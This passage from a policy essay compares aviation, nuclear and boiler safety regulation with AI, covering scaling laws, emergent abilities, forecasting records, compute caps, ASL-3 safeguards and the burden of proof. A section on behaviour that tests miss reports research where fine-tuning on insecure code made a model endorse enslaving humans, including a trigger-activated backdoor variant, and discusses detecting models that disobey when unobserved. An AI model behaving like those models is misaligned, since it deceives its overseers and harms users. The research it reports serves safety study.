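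Downer thinks tests can't represent real flight well enough. Regulators test engines, for example, by firing birds from a cannon into a running engine, using freshly killed birds because thawed ones lose moisture. Experts still argue about which birds to use, how many and at what speed. The calculation that assumes engines fail independently has the same weakness, because birds fly in flocks and may hit both engines at once. Such small doubts matter a great deal when the target failure rate is 1 in a billion, though they wouldn't matter much at 1 in 1,000.

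Yet the predictions have mostly been right. Airlines have flown thousands of similar jets for so many hours that their records can confirm even very low failure rates. Downer concludes that regulators really rely on those records. Regulators look at how earlier aircraft performed, check that the changes won't make the new model less reliable, and expect it to do about as well.

Conservative engineering rules depend first on stable designs. Manufacturers have refined the same basic jetliner for almost 70 years, and they have turned down or delayed changes that would have saved money. They waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls and composite materials for decades before putting them into airliners.

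Long service then provides the evidence and reveals problems that tests miss. Two Comets, early British jetliners, broke up in 1954 (Downer gives the years as 1953 and 1954) after tests had not shown how stress built up at the corners of their windows. Airliners have had rounded windows ever since.

Engineers also have to learn from how their designs perform in service. In 1988 an 18-foot strip of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 over Hawaii, and a flight attendant died. Downer explains that Boeing had divided the fuselage skin into ten-inch panels so that a crack would stop after opening one small flap. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches. Experts had trusted this safeguard, but it failed because salt water had seeped between the layers of metal, causing corrosion and fatigue.

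These lessons are often very specific, such as how cracks form between rivets in damp, salty air, and would lose much of their value if the next aircraft had no rivets. Downer therefore thinks stability, experience and learning are effective only in combination. A regulator can predict a failure rate from a stable design and a long record, but a manufacturer that wants to lower the rate must also investigate its failures.

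The argument is persuasive, though "stable" is rather loosely defined in it. Downer acknowledges that many aviation engineers regarded composite airframes as a radical innovation. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he concedes that regulators can never perfectly define a "light modification". A manufacturer has a financial reason to describe a new aircraft as a light modification of an old one, because regulators then examine it less closely.

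### Why reactors never caught up

Reactors have had none of these advantages to the same degree. In 2011 the world had roughly 400 operating reactors. Even if all 400 had run without a break since the mid-1950s, they would have accumulated only about 200 million hours, too few to demonstrate a failure rate of one per billion hours. Reactors also come in several types and generations, and builders adapt each plant to its site.

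Because reactors vary so much, people can dismiss an accident at one as irrelevant to the rest. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed how different those reactors were. Downer replies that anyone who ignores other plants' accidents when judging a reactor must also ignore their years of safe operation. The historical estimates he cites range from one serious meltdown per 1,300 reactor-years to one per 3,600. Those rates are roughly 6 to 15 times the one in WASH-1400, although that study covered only two American plants.

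France is a partial exception, because it built 34 reactors of about 900 megawatts to closely related designs. Running all 34 for forty years would give only about 12 million hours of operation. Standard designs help operators learn from one another, but they can't make up for so little operating experience.

Downer wants regulators to study the consequences of a major accident again, as well as its probability. They studied consequences in WASH-740 in 1957, but he thinks WASH-1400 gave them a reason to stop. His proposal fits the history of the siting rule, which was most useful when it assumed that prevention had failed.

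### Concorde's one crash

Concorde's designers gave up aviation's usual caution, and much of what engineers had learned from slower jets no longer applied. The supersonic airliner cruised at 1,354 miles per hour, more than twice the speed of today's jetliners. It needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys, unusual landing gear and a nose that moved so that the pilots could see the runway.

Only 14 Concordes entered service. Between 1976 and 2003 they made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, near Paris in July 2000. Downer compares this with about 232 million flights by the Boeing 737 in the same period. That figure looks too high, since Boeing had built fewer than 5,000 737s by 2003 and many of them were fairly new. But even with half that many flights, a fleet with Concorde's rate of fatal crashes per flight would have had more than 2,000 of them.

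One crash is too little evidence for Downer's conclusion that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jetliners. With a single crash in 50,000 flights, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 2 million flights to 1 in 9,000, and the lower rate would not be unusual for a jetliner of that period. Concorde's perfect record before July 2000 was equally weak evidence that it was safe. The firmer conclusion is that nobody could tell how safe it was, even after 27 years of service, because so few of them flew.

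### The Boeing 787's battery

Even a cautious industry changes, so regulators need a way to handle new features. The steamboat act of 1871 let the national board approve a boiler that wasn't made of riveted plates if the board had evidence that it was as strong and safe as the best riveted one. The FAA uses "special conditions" when its existing rules don't cover an unusual feature of an aircraft.

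The Federal Aviation Administration wrote special conditions in 2007 for the large lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, which required, among other things, that the design prevent uncontrolled overheating. Boeing predicted that a battery cell would vent hot gas less than once in 10 million flight hours.

In January 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked 787 in Boston. Nine days later, smoke from a battery on another 787 forced an emergency landing in Japan. The fleet had flown only about 52,000 hours, so the observed rate was one event in about 26,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted maximum. If Boeing's prediction had been right, the chance of two or more events in that many hours would have been about 1 in 75,000.

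American investigators traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one cell, which overheated and caused neighbouring cells to overheat too. They blamed Boeing for not designing against the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing. The special conditions had covered this danger, but the evidence that the battery met them was weak. It came from tests and analysis because no airliner had a long record with a battery like this.

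The FAA grounded the American fleet, and other countries did the same. Flights resumed after about three months, although investigators still didn't know what had caused the short circuit. Boeing put more insulation between the cells and enclosed each battery in a steel box that vented outside the aircraft. Boeing assumed that a cell might still fail and designed these changes to limit the damage. When a cell vented on a parked 787 in Tokyo in January 2014, the damage stayed inside the box.

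### How much of the premise survives

Aviation does depend on stable designs, as the critics say, but regulation began before designs were stable. The American government began certifying aircraft in the 1920s, when designs were changing quickly, and the first jetliners had serious faults. Manufacturers later kept their designs stable because they had learned what consequences changes could have. AI developers could also choose to change their models more slowly, and regulators could reward this by, for instance, asking for less new evidence about a model that closely resembled an old one. They would first have to find out whether small changes to an AI model have only small effects, which may often be untrue.

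The claim that designs were stable when their rules were written is mostly false for reactors. Reactors grew fivefold in size within a decade, and regulators' list of possible accidents left out important ones. But regulators knew how much radioactive material a core contained, so they could plan for a severe release without knowing its cause. AI has no equally clear upper limit on harm, and whether training compute could serve as one depends on how well it predicts what a model can do.

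Boilers are the best evidence that regulators can limit a technology before they understand it. Congress set a useful pressure limit when many people still misunderstood why boilers exploded. But inspectors could test each boiler at one and a half times its working pressure to see whether it held. An AI company can test its model with harder tasks or more determined attackers, but nobody knows which test would be equivalent to testing a boiler at 165 psi.

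## Whether capabilities can be predicted from what goes into training

A cap on training compute prevents harm only if models trained below it cannot do much damage. Whether a regulator can count on that depends on what the regulator is trying to predict. People who argue about how predictable AI is may have any of these in mind:

- training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text
- the average score on many benchmarks, or standard tests
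- a particular dangerous skill, such as taking over a company's network
- behaviour in unusual situations, including ones that nobody tested

Researchers can forecast training loss well and average scores fairly well. They can forecast a particular skill only sometimes, and they have little idea how to forecast behaviour in unusual situations.

### A formula for training loss

During pre-training, a language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and training loss is the average over many tokens. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

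Hoffmann and colleagues popularised the usual formula for this loss in 2022, as Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) recount in *Small-Scale Experiments*. In its most common notation, it is:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A / N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B / D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these extra losses shrink as N and D grow. Researchers find E, A, B, α and β by fitting the formula to the results of smaller training runs.

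Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so the formula also links loss to compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, A at 406, B at 411, α at 0.34 and β at 0.28. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^23 operations, and the predicted loss is about 1.94. Using ten times as many weights and ten times as much data multiplies compute by a hundred and lowers the predicted loss to about 1.81. The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from about 14% to about 16%. A regulator could not tell from those figures whether the larger model can write a working cyberattack.

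Loss has fallen predictably over many orders of magnitude of compute, so this formula is the closest thing in AI to the boiler formula, but it is much easier to get wrong. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues concluded that developers should increase the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Hoffmann and colleagues later found that both should grow at the same rate. Developers who followed the earlier advice gave their models too little data. Other researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count the weights and how to tune small models.

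Lourie and colleagues found that tuning matters most. Tuning means choosing settings such as how far each mistake should move the weights, and small models are very sensitive to these choices. The researchers fitted the formula to models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested it on models with up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings for each model size, they found no scaling law. With 64 combinations they could see the law but not measure it precisely, and with 256 it was accurate. They warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even then. A regulator would therefore need to know how carefully a developer had tuned the small models behind its forecast.

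Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, but the link is weaker if the data differed. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) reports that models trained with equal compute on different data scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Nobody knows how to give training data a rating comparable to the tensile strength that manufacturers could stamp on a boiler plate.

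### Sudden abilities and all-or-nothing scores

An ability is called emergent if it appears in a larger or newly trained model after smaller models showed little sign of it. Wei and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of examples. In one, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 hardly ever solved simple arithmetic problems, such as adding three-digit numbers, until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, when accuracy rose sharply. Anyone extrapolating from the smaller versions would have predicted that the larger ones would fail too.

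Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that many of these jumps came from the way researchers marked the answers. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two all-or-nothing measures. One gave credit only for an exact match with the correct answer, and the other only for choosing the right option from a list. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for sums that were nearly right, its arithmetic scores rose smoothly with model size.

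A task with ten steps shows how this happens. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes the whole task with probability p^10:

| Chance of success at each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

The model's accuracy on each step rises by five points from one row to the next, but its score on the whole task rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. A much weaker model that gets each step right half the time would complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who gave it a few dozen attempts would probably record a score of zero.

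A regulator may care about the jump even if the scoring explains it, because harm is often all-or-nothing too. An attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed to take over a network has not taken it over. Claude Mythos Preview, for example, completed the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If the steps were independent and equally hard, that would imply a success rate of about 96% per step. Under the same assumptions, raising the success rate per step from 90% to about 96% would raise the share of attempts that complete the attack from about 3% to about 30%.

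Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful to regulators because it suggests how to get early warning. Testers who count the steps a model completes can see it improving long before it completes a whole attack. The AI Security Institute reports this number. The warning is less reliable when one step is much harder than the rest. If no model can complete step seven of a ten-step attack, the score for the whole attack stays at zero however good models become at the other nine steps, and it may jump when a model learns step seven.

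*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, reports that better scoring does not remove every jump. One reason is that training starts from random weights, so two models of the same size can end up with different abilities by chance. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers reset the top layer of existing language models several times and trained them further. They concluded that sudden jumps reflect scores that fall into separate clusters, with some runs acquiring an ability and others missing it.

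*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten random starts for each size. During training, a model's score on a task rose sharply when the model learned which earlier words to draw on for that task, and the timing of this learning was partly random. Earlier work had found that larger models succeed more often.

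If frontier models behave the same way, no single amount of compute separates models that have a skill from models that lack it. Suppose that 10% of training runs at a certain size produce a dangerous skill. A regulator who tested one model of that size would miss the danger 90% of the time. But if ten developers each trained such a model, there would be a 65% chance that at least one model had the skill. The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, though, and few people outside the largest companies could afford to train a frontier model ten times to check whether the same is true at that scale.

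### Forecasting a score from smaller models

Developers also want to forecast abilities, so that they know what an expensive model can do before they pay for it. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend.

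Small changes in the test could also change the result. On a set of common-sense questions, one group found that scores went up and down, while another found a clean trend. The groups' experiments differed in the number of answers the models could choose from, among other things.

The figure of 39% is low partly because the researchers looked for something close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Tasks whose scores follow an S-shaped curve counted as unpredictable, although a forecaster who knew the shape of the curve might predict those scores well. Other researchers have had more success. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) finds that the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks follows a simple law in training compute, as long as the ratio of data to weights stays fixed. Logarithms help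 with tasks that have many steps, since the logarithm of p^10 is ten times the logarithm of p.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict other models' scores from their loss on individual tokens. The network's average error over 66 tasks was about 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

Average scores are easier to forecast than individual ones. If 100 skills each appeared suddenly, but at different amounts of compute, their average score would rise smoothly, about one point at a time. A forecaster could extend that trend with confidence but couldn't tell from it whether the next skill would be writing poetry or attacking a power grid.

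A skill is hardest to predict when every small model lacks it, because scores that are all zero show no trend to extend. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) get around this by giving small models help with each problem and measuring how their scores change as the help increases. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden. A third lets a stronger model influence each word the smaller one writes.

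Scores rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored almost zero without it. More help also had much the same effect as more compute. The researchers could therefore fit one curve to both and use it to estimate a large model's score without help.

They tried this on a series of models that differed mainly in size, using a test of school-level maths problems. They used models trained with at most 10^20 operations to forecast the score of a model trained with 10^23, a thousand times as many. The forecast was within 3 points of the large model's actual score of 25.9%. A standard curve fitted to the same small models gave a forecast 13 points too low. Across several series of models and three tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

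This is the best evidence so far that researchers can predict a skill while small models still fail completely. A safety tester could do something similar with the 32-step attack by starting a model at step 10 or step 20. But the method needs an existing task, usually with a solution, so it can't predict a skill that nobody thought to test. It also assumes that the developer trains the large model much as it trained the small ones.

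### How forecasts have turned out

Regulators also need to know what next year's models will do, and that depends on new methods as well as compute. There are now enough of these forecasts to check their accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median answers in a survey with what had happened by the end of 2025. Todd (2026) does the same for his own and other people's forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

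| Test | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems (Epoch AI) | 40% by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer (Epoch AI) | 60% by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity skills (Epoch AI) | 62% by the end of 2025 | 82% |
| FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |

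Todd's forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro were higher than most people's, but models still passed both about a year early. He had expected a score of 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small step, though it is a doubling and, on a steady exponential trend, takes as long as a rise from 10% to 20%.

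AI's progress in mathematics surprised people most. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In November 2026, an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

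Some forecasts were slightly too high. In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted that by early 2026 the best AI agents would succeed on 87% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing software. The best models available by early 2026 managed about 81%. The researchers had tested six forecasting methods on 38 earlier models before choosing one, which may help explain why they came fairly close. Company leaders were also slightly too optimistic, according to Todd.

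For safety, the direction of a forecast's error matters as much as its size. A regulator who relied on a forecast that was too high would impose a rule earlier than necessary, but a low forecast might delay the rule until after the danger had arrived. The Epoch AI survey's one large error was on cybersecurity, the subject closest to a dangerous skill, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

Forecasters also have to guess whether the trend will change. METR estimates, mainly from an index that combines many benchmarks, that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After a year at that rate, a forecast that extended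 the old trend would be about 11 months behind.

METR's estimate could be well off. It falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models, as Lorica notes, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were 1.3 or 3. The estimate also depends on models the public cannot see. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A regulator who watched only public releases would have noticed the change later. And because the index is an average, a regulator could forecast it perfectly and still not know which skills were about to appear.

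### Behaviour that tests do not reveal

A model's behaviour can change a great deal with almost no extra compute. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment* by fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 example conversations. In each one, a user asked for help with code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained no other kind of bad behaviour.

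The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice to people who had asked for something harmless. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to these questions.

Two further experiments suggest that behaviour is even harder to predict from training data. In one, the user in the examples explained that the flawed code was for a computer security class, and the fine-tuned model did not become misaligned in this way. The code was just as flawed, so a filter that looked only for bad code would have treated both sets of examples alike. In the other, the examples contained flawed code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. That model seemed normal in tests without the trigger but gave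 misaligned answers when the researchers included it.

Fine-tuning on 6,000 short examples takes a negligible fraction of the compute used to train a model like GPT-4o. A rule that required new tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute would not have required any for this fine-tuning, and a cap on compute would not have prevented the change. By contrast, a boiler repair that uses a thousandth of the original steel can't alter the strength of the whole shell.

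Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) later reported in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions producing far more of it than others. They could partly predict a model's score on each question from its internal activity before the fine-tuning. This might one day help developers find a model's weak points in advance, but they would still need to know which questions to ask.

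Models can also be inconsistent when nobody has tampered with them. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, measured this with *Humanity's First Exam*. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. Kelly and colleagues asked 18 models each question several times.

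The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to answer every variant in a family correctly on every repeated try, they averaged 85.8%, and the best reached 92.4%. All five could solve every family at least once, so they failed through inconsistency rather than a lack of ability. Some smaller models did far worse, and one was consistently right on fewer than a fifth of the families.

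Most of the errors (73%) involved seeing what was in a picture. Extra reasoning helped much less with these than with errors on text, so giving a model more compute when it runs may not fix them.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But even a small error rate adds up over many requests. If a model gets each request right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 5% chance of handling 100 requests without a mistake. An engineer who put such a model in charge of cooling a chemical vessel would have to plan for its mistakes, despite its high single-try score.

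### Training compute as a ceiling on harm

A reactor's power limits how much radioactive iodine its core can hold, so regulators could assume a severe release without predicting the accident that would cause it. They could use training compute the same way if it limited a model's capabilities and if those capabilities limited the harm the model could cause.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether compute limits ability. The researchers collected results for about 7,000 models or versions of models. To measure the highest scores without relying on outliers, they estimated the score that only 2% of models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. At 10^24 operations, where MIRI's draft treaty would set its cap, that score was 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on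 hard maths problems and 42% on difficult science questions.

They then drew this line from older models and checked whether newer ones stayed below it. On four of six tests, the share of newer models above the line was within 2 percentage points of what they expected. In maths, newer models kept rising above it. The researchers acknowledge that a new training method could raise the line on any test.

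For knowledge and some kinds of reasoning, then, compute did set something like an upper limit on performance. But each check looked only about three months ahead, and a cap would have to last for years. The maths result is also a bad sign, because developers have put so much effort into improving reasoning after pre-training, and a dangerous skill may depend more on reasoning than on knowledge. Even if the line were perfectly stable, one model in 50 would be above it, whereas the amount of iodine in a reactor core can never exceed its physical limit.

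The link from ability to harm is even weaker, because harm also depends on who uses a model, how many copies they run and what they connect those copies to. Training compute doesn't limit any of these. A regulator could assume that somebody will put a model to the most harmful use it is capable of, but would still need to know what that use is.

Compute may be more useful as the basis of a test like the steamboat inspectors' water test, which put boilers under more than their working pressure. If a regulator capped training at 10^24 operations, testers could take models trained with 10^25 and try to get dangerous skills out of them, using the best fine-tuning, tools and hints available. If the testers failed repeatedly, models trained with a tenth as much compute would probably lack those skills too. The testers would need several models from different developers, because any one model might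 lack a skill by chance.

Developers have already trained models that large, so a regulator could start at once. The test would cover only the skills somebody looked for, and a success would show that the cap might be too high but not where it should be. The regulator would also have to repeat the test at least once a year, because better methods keep reducing the compute each skill requires.

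## Who must prove what when capability cannot be measured

When tests can't show whether a model is dangerous, its developer or a regulator still has to decide what to do with it. People who agree that nobody can calculate a safety margin for AI disagree about that decision. Some want strict safeguards until the developer has ruled out the danger, some want developers to stop building more capable models, and others oppose any advance limits on development. Much of the disagreement is about who has to prove their case.

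### How the burden of proof changes the answer

Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent $100 billion of harm if the model turned out to be dangerous. If p is the chance that the model is dangerous, H the harm and C the cost, the safeguard is worth having when:

p × H > C, or p > C / H

Here C / H is 1 in 1,000. Suppose experts' estimates of p range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, and no test can narrow the range. A regulator who expects the developer to prove safety will require the safeguard, because p could be above 1 in 1,000. A regulator who expects the government to prove danger won't require it, because p could be below 1 in 1,000.

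Taking a midpoint between the two extremes doesn't help much, because the ordinary average (about 1 in 40) favours the safeguard but the midpoint on a logarithmic scale (about 1 in 1,400) doesn't.

### Strict safeguards by default

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than its earlier models had, without knowing whether the new model needed them. The company grades its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic explained that its policy at the time required a higher level if a model had reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The relevant danger was that a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

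The new level, ASL-3, added classifiers that monitored users' requests and the model's answers and blocked a narrow range of material about these weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop long, detailed assistance, not to hide single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. Running the classifiers took moderately more computing power, and they sometimes blocked legitimate questions. Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if it later concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

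Test results still played a part. Opus 4 did clearly better on key evaluations than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic had ruled out the need for ASL-3 for Sonnet 3.7, but gave this improvement as the reason it could not do so for Opus 4.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that Agent could do this, but it applied the safeguards for High models.

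The test results were mixed. On 108 questions about fixing laboratory protocols, Agent scored higher than earlier models but below the median expert's 42%. On 350 virology questions, it did no better than earlier models, although all of them beat the average human score of 40%. Outside testers also chose ten very hard biology questions that required searching the literature. Agent answered four correctly, while OpenAI's earlier model o3 averaged 1.5.

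OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and that several small improvements could together take a model past it. It also warned that its tests gave only a lower bound on what Agent could do. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, defended the decision to act without definitive evidence. *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as an example for other developers. OpenAI later treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same way.

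The companies gave up fairly little by being cautious in both cases, since they still released their models and few customers need detailed help with pathogens. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is better evidence of what a company will do when caution means giving up a product.

Anthropic has since relaxed the standard of proof it sets for itself. Its February 2026 policy recommends that developers of models at certain capability levels give a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company doesn't commit to meeting that standard unless others do. It does commit to at least ASL-3 safeguards for models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever its competitors do.

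### Acting on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic decided, based on a forecast, that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The threshold requires its models to make as much progress in one year as they would have made in two at the earlier pace, and the company may either observe this doubling or expect it. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

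Anthropic announced the decision in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for the public sale of its shares. A system card dated the day before stated that the company's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the system card was about one model, while the filing was about the company's future progress.

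There is a good reason to count forecasts as evidence: benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. If the pace doubles and a company needs six months of results to be sure, it will have made a year's worth of progress at the old rate by then. On November 2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The measurements were also too close to the twofold threshold to settle the question. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that progress had sped up 1.97-fold, and the gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in such estimates. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already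 crossed the threshold.

But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. Anthropic did not reveal which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR could not publish the company's forecasts. Anthropic's arguments from present evidence have had problems too. METR (2026) concluded in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it drew on a survey of model use whose sample was too small and whose questions were not detailed enough.

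Anthropic does not have to stop when it reaches the threshold. It plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems, and test its models' alignment more systematically. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the whole industry in September to improve AI more slowly. But Anthropic says it can't commit to acting alone on its most demanding recommendations for the industry.

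### Affirmative safety

Under a company's own policy, the company chooses the threshold and decides whether it has met it. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators instead list the major risks and set a maximum acceptable probability for each. Developers would have to show regulators that their work keeps each risk below its limit before they develop or deploy a high-risk system.

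The paper suggests illustrative risk limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons and for widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. It doesn't specify a period or whether the limits apply to each model. If developers released ten models a year, a limit of 1 in 100,000 per model would allow a total risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year.

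Developers could offer evidence about a model's behaviour, internal workings or training. For example, a regulator could give a developer 100 models that behave identically in a set of tests, some of which have learned to disobey when nobody appears to be watching. The developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone. Succeeding in repeated trials would be strong evidence that the developer could detect deception, at least of the kinds included in the trials.

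Wasil and colleagues acknowledge that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced findings that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument. Experience couldn't provide enough evidence either. By the rule of thumb used for staged releases, showing that a yearly risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without a catastrophe. A regulator who strictly enforced such limits would probably have to reject every advanced model today. ASL-3 and affirmative safety both put the burden of proof on the developer, but affirmative safety requires so much more proof that it could lead to a ban, while ASL-3 leads to a release with extra safeguards.

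### The case for a halt

The reliability engineer writing for MIRI would accept a ban on building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the engineer's experience, mature industries do not begin an operation unless they can guarantee its safety with the required confidence. They sometimes accept large risks to informed volunteers, as NASA does in tolerating a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on a mission. People who live near a refinery have not volunteered, so companies apply a much stricter standard to accidents that could poison a city.

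For AI, the engineer starts with a 2023 survey in which the median expert put the chance of human extinction at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. By comparison, the Manhattan Project physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance of an atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. He set this limit before his colleagues calculated whether it could happen. A 5% risk is about 17,000 times that limit.

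The engineer very roughly estimates that an international ban on superintelligence would reduce the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that a massive investment in alignment research would reduce it by another factor of 10. At best, the two measures together would reduce a 5% risk to 1 in 20,000, which is still about 17 times Compton's limit.

The survey collected opinions rather than measurements, and it covered the whole field of AI rather than one project or one year. The engineer acknowledges both problems, and also that the comparison leaves out the benefits of AI. But the argument doesn't depend on an accurate number, because the risk would still exceed Compton's limit even if the experts' estimate were 1,000 times too high. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to think the risk is far lower still, or that the benefits justify accepting more risk than Compton would.

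Better tests might not provide the missing proof. The engineer worries that training a model to pass tests for deception may also teach it to deceive more skilfully, which would hide a problem that operators could otherwise have seen and fixed.

The argument for a halt is weakest where it compares AI with mature industries, because those industries, including nuclear power, gained much of their knowledge by operating before they could prove they were safe. The best reply is that people survived the early accidents and learned from them, but nobody would be left to learn from extinction. The argument therefore depends on the harm being impossible to recover from. It is much less persuasive for cyberattacks or fraud, which do serious damage but leave people able to change the rules.

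### The case against limits on development

Koonin (2026), a physicist and former US energy official, agrees in *Regulating AI Development* that developers don't fully understand their models. He also doubts that safety tests before release would work, because the risks are so broad and the technology changes so quickly. Yet he concludes that governments should not try to prevent the development of more capable AI.

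He gives three reasons. Inspectors can watch for enrichment plants and bomb-grade uranium, but AI training leaves no comparable trace. Countries would break an agreement once it required large sacrifices, because AI brings military as well as economic power. And limits would deprive people of better medicine, forecasts and software, so voters would not support them for long.

Verification seems easier than he suggests for the largest training runs. His example is a model with 70 billion weights, trained on rented computers that could be mistaken for a weather forecaster's. Training it with about 6 × 10^23 operations would take 1,000 H100 chips about two weeks at half speed, so he is probably right that a developer could hide it. But 10^26 operations would take 100,000 of those chips more than three weeks, and the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts. Inspectors could plausibly find such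 a site. His argument will become stronger as better methods let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute.

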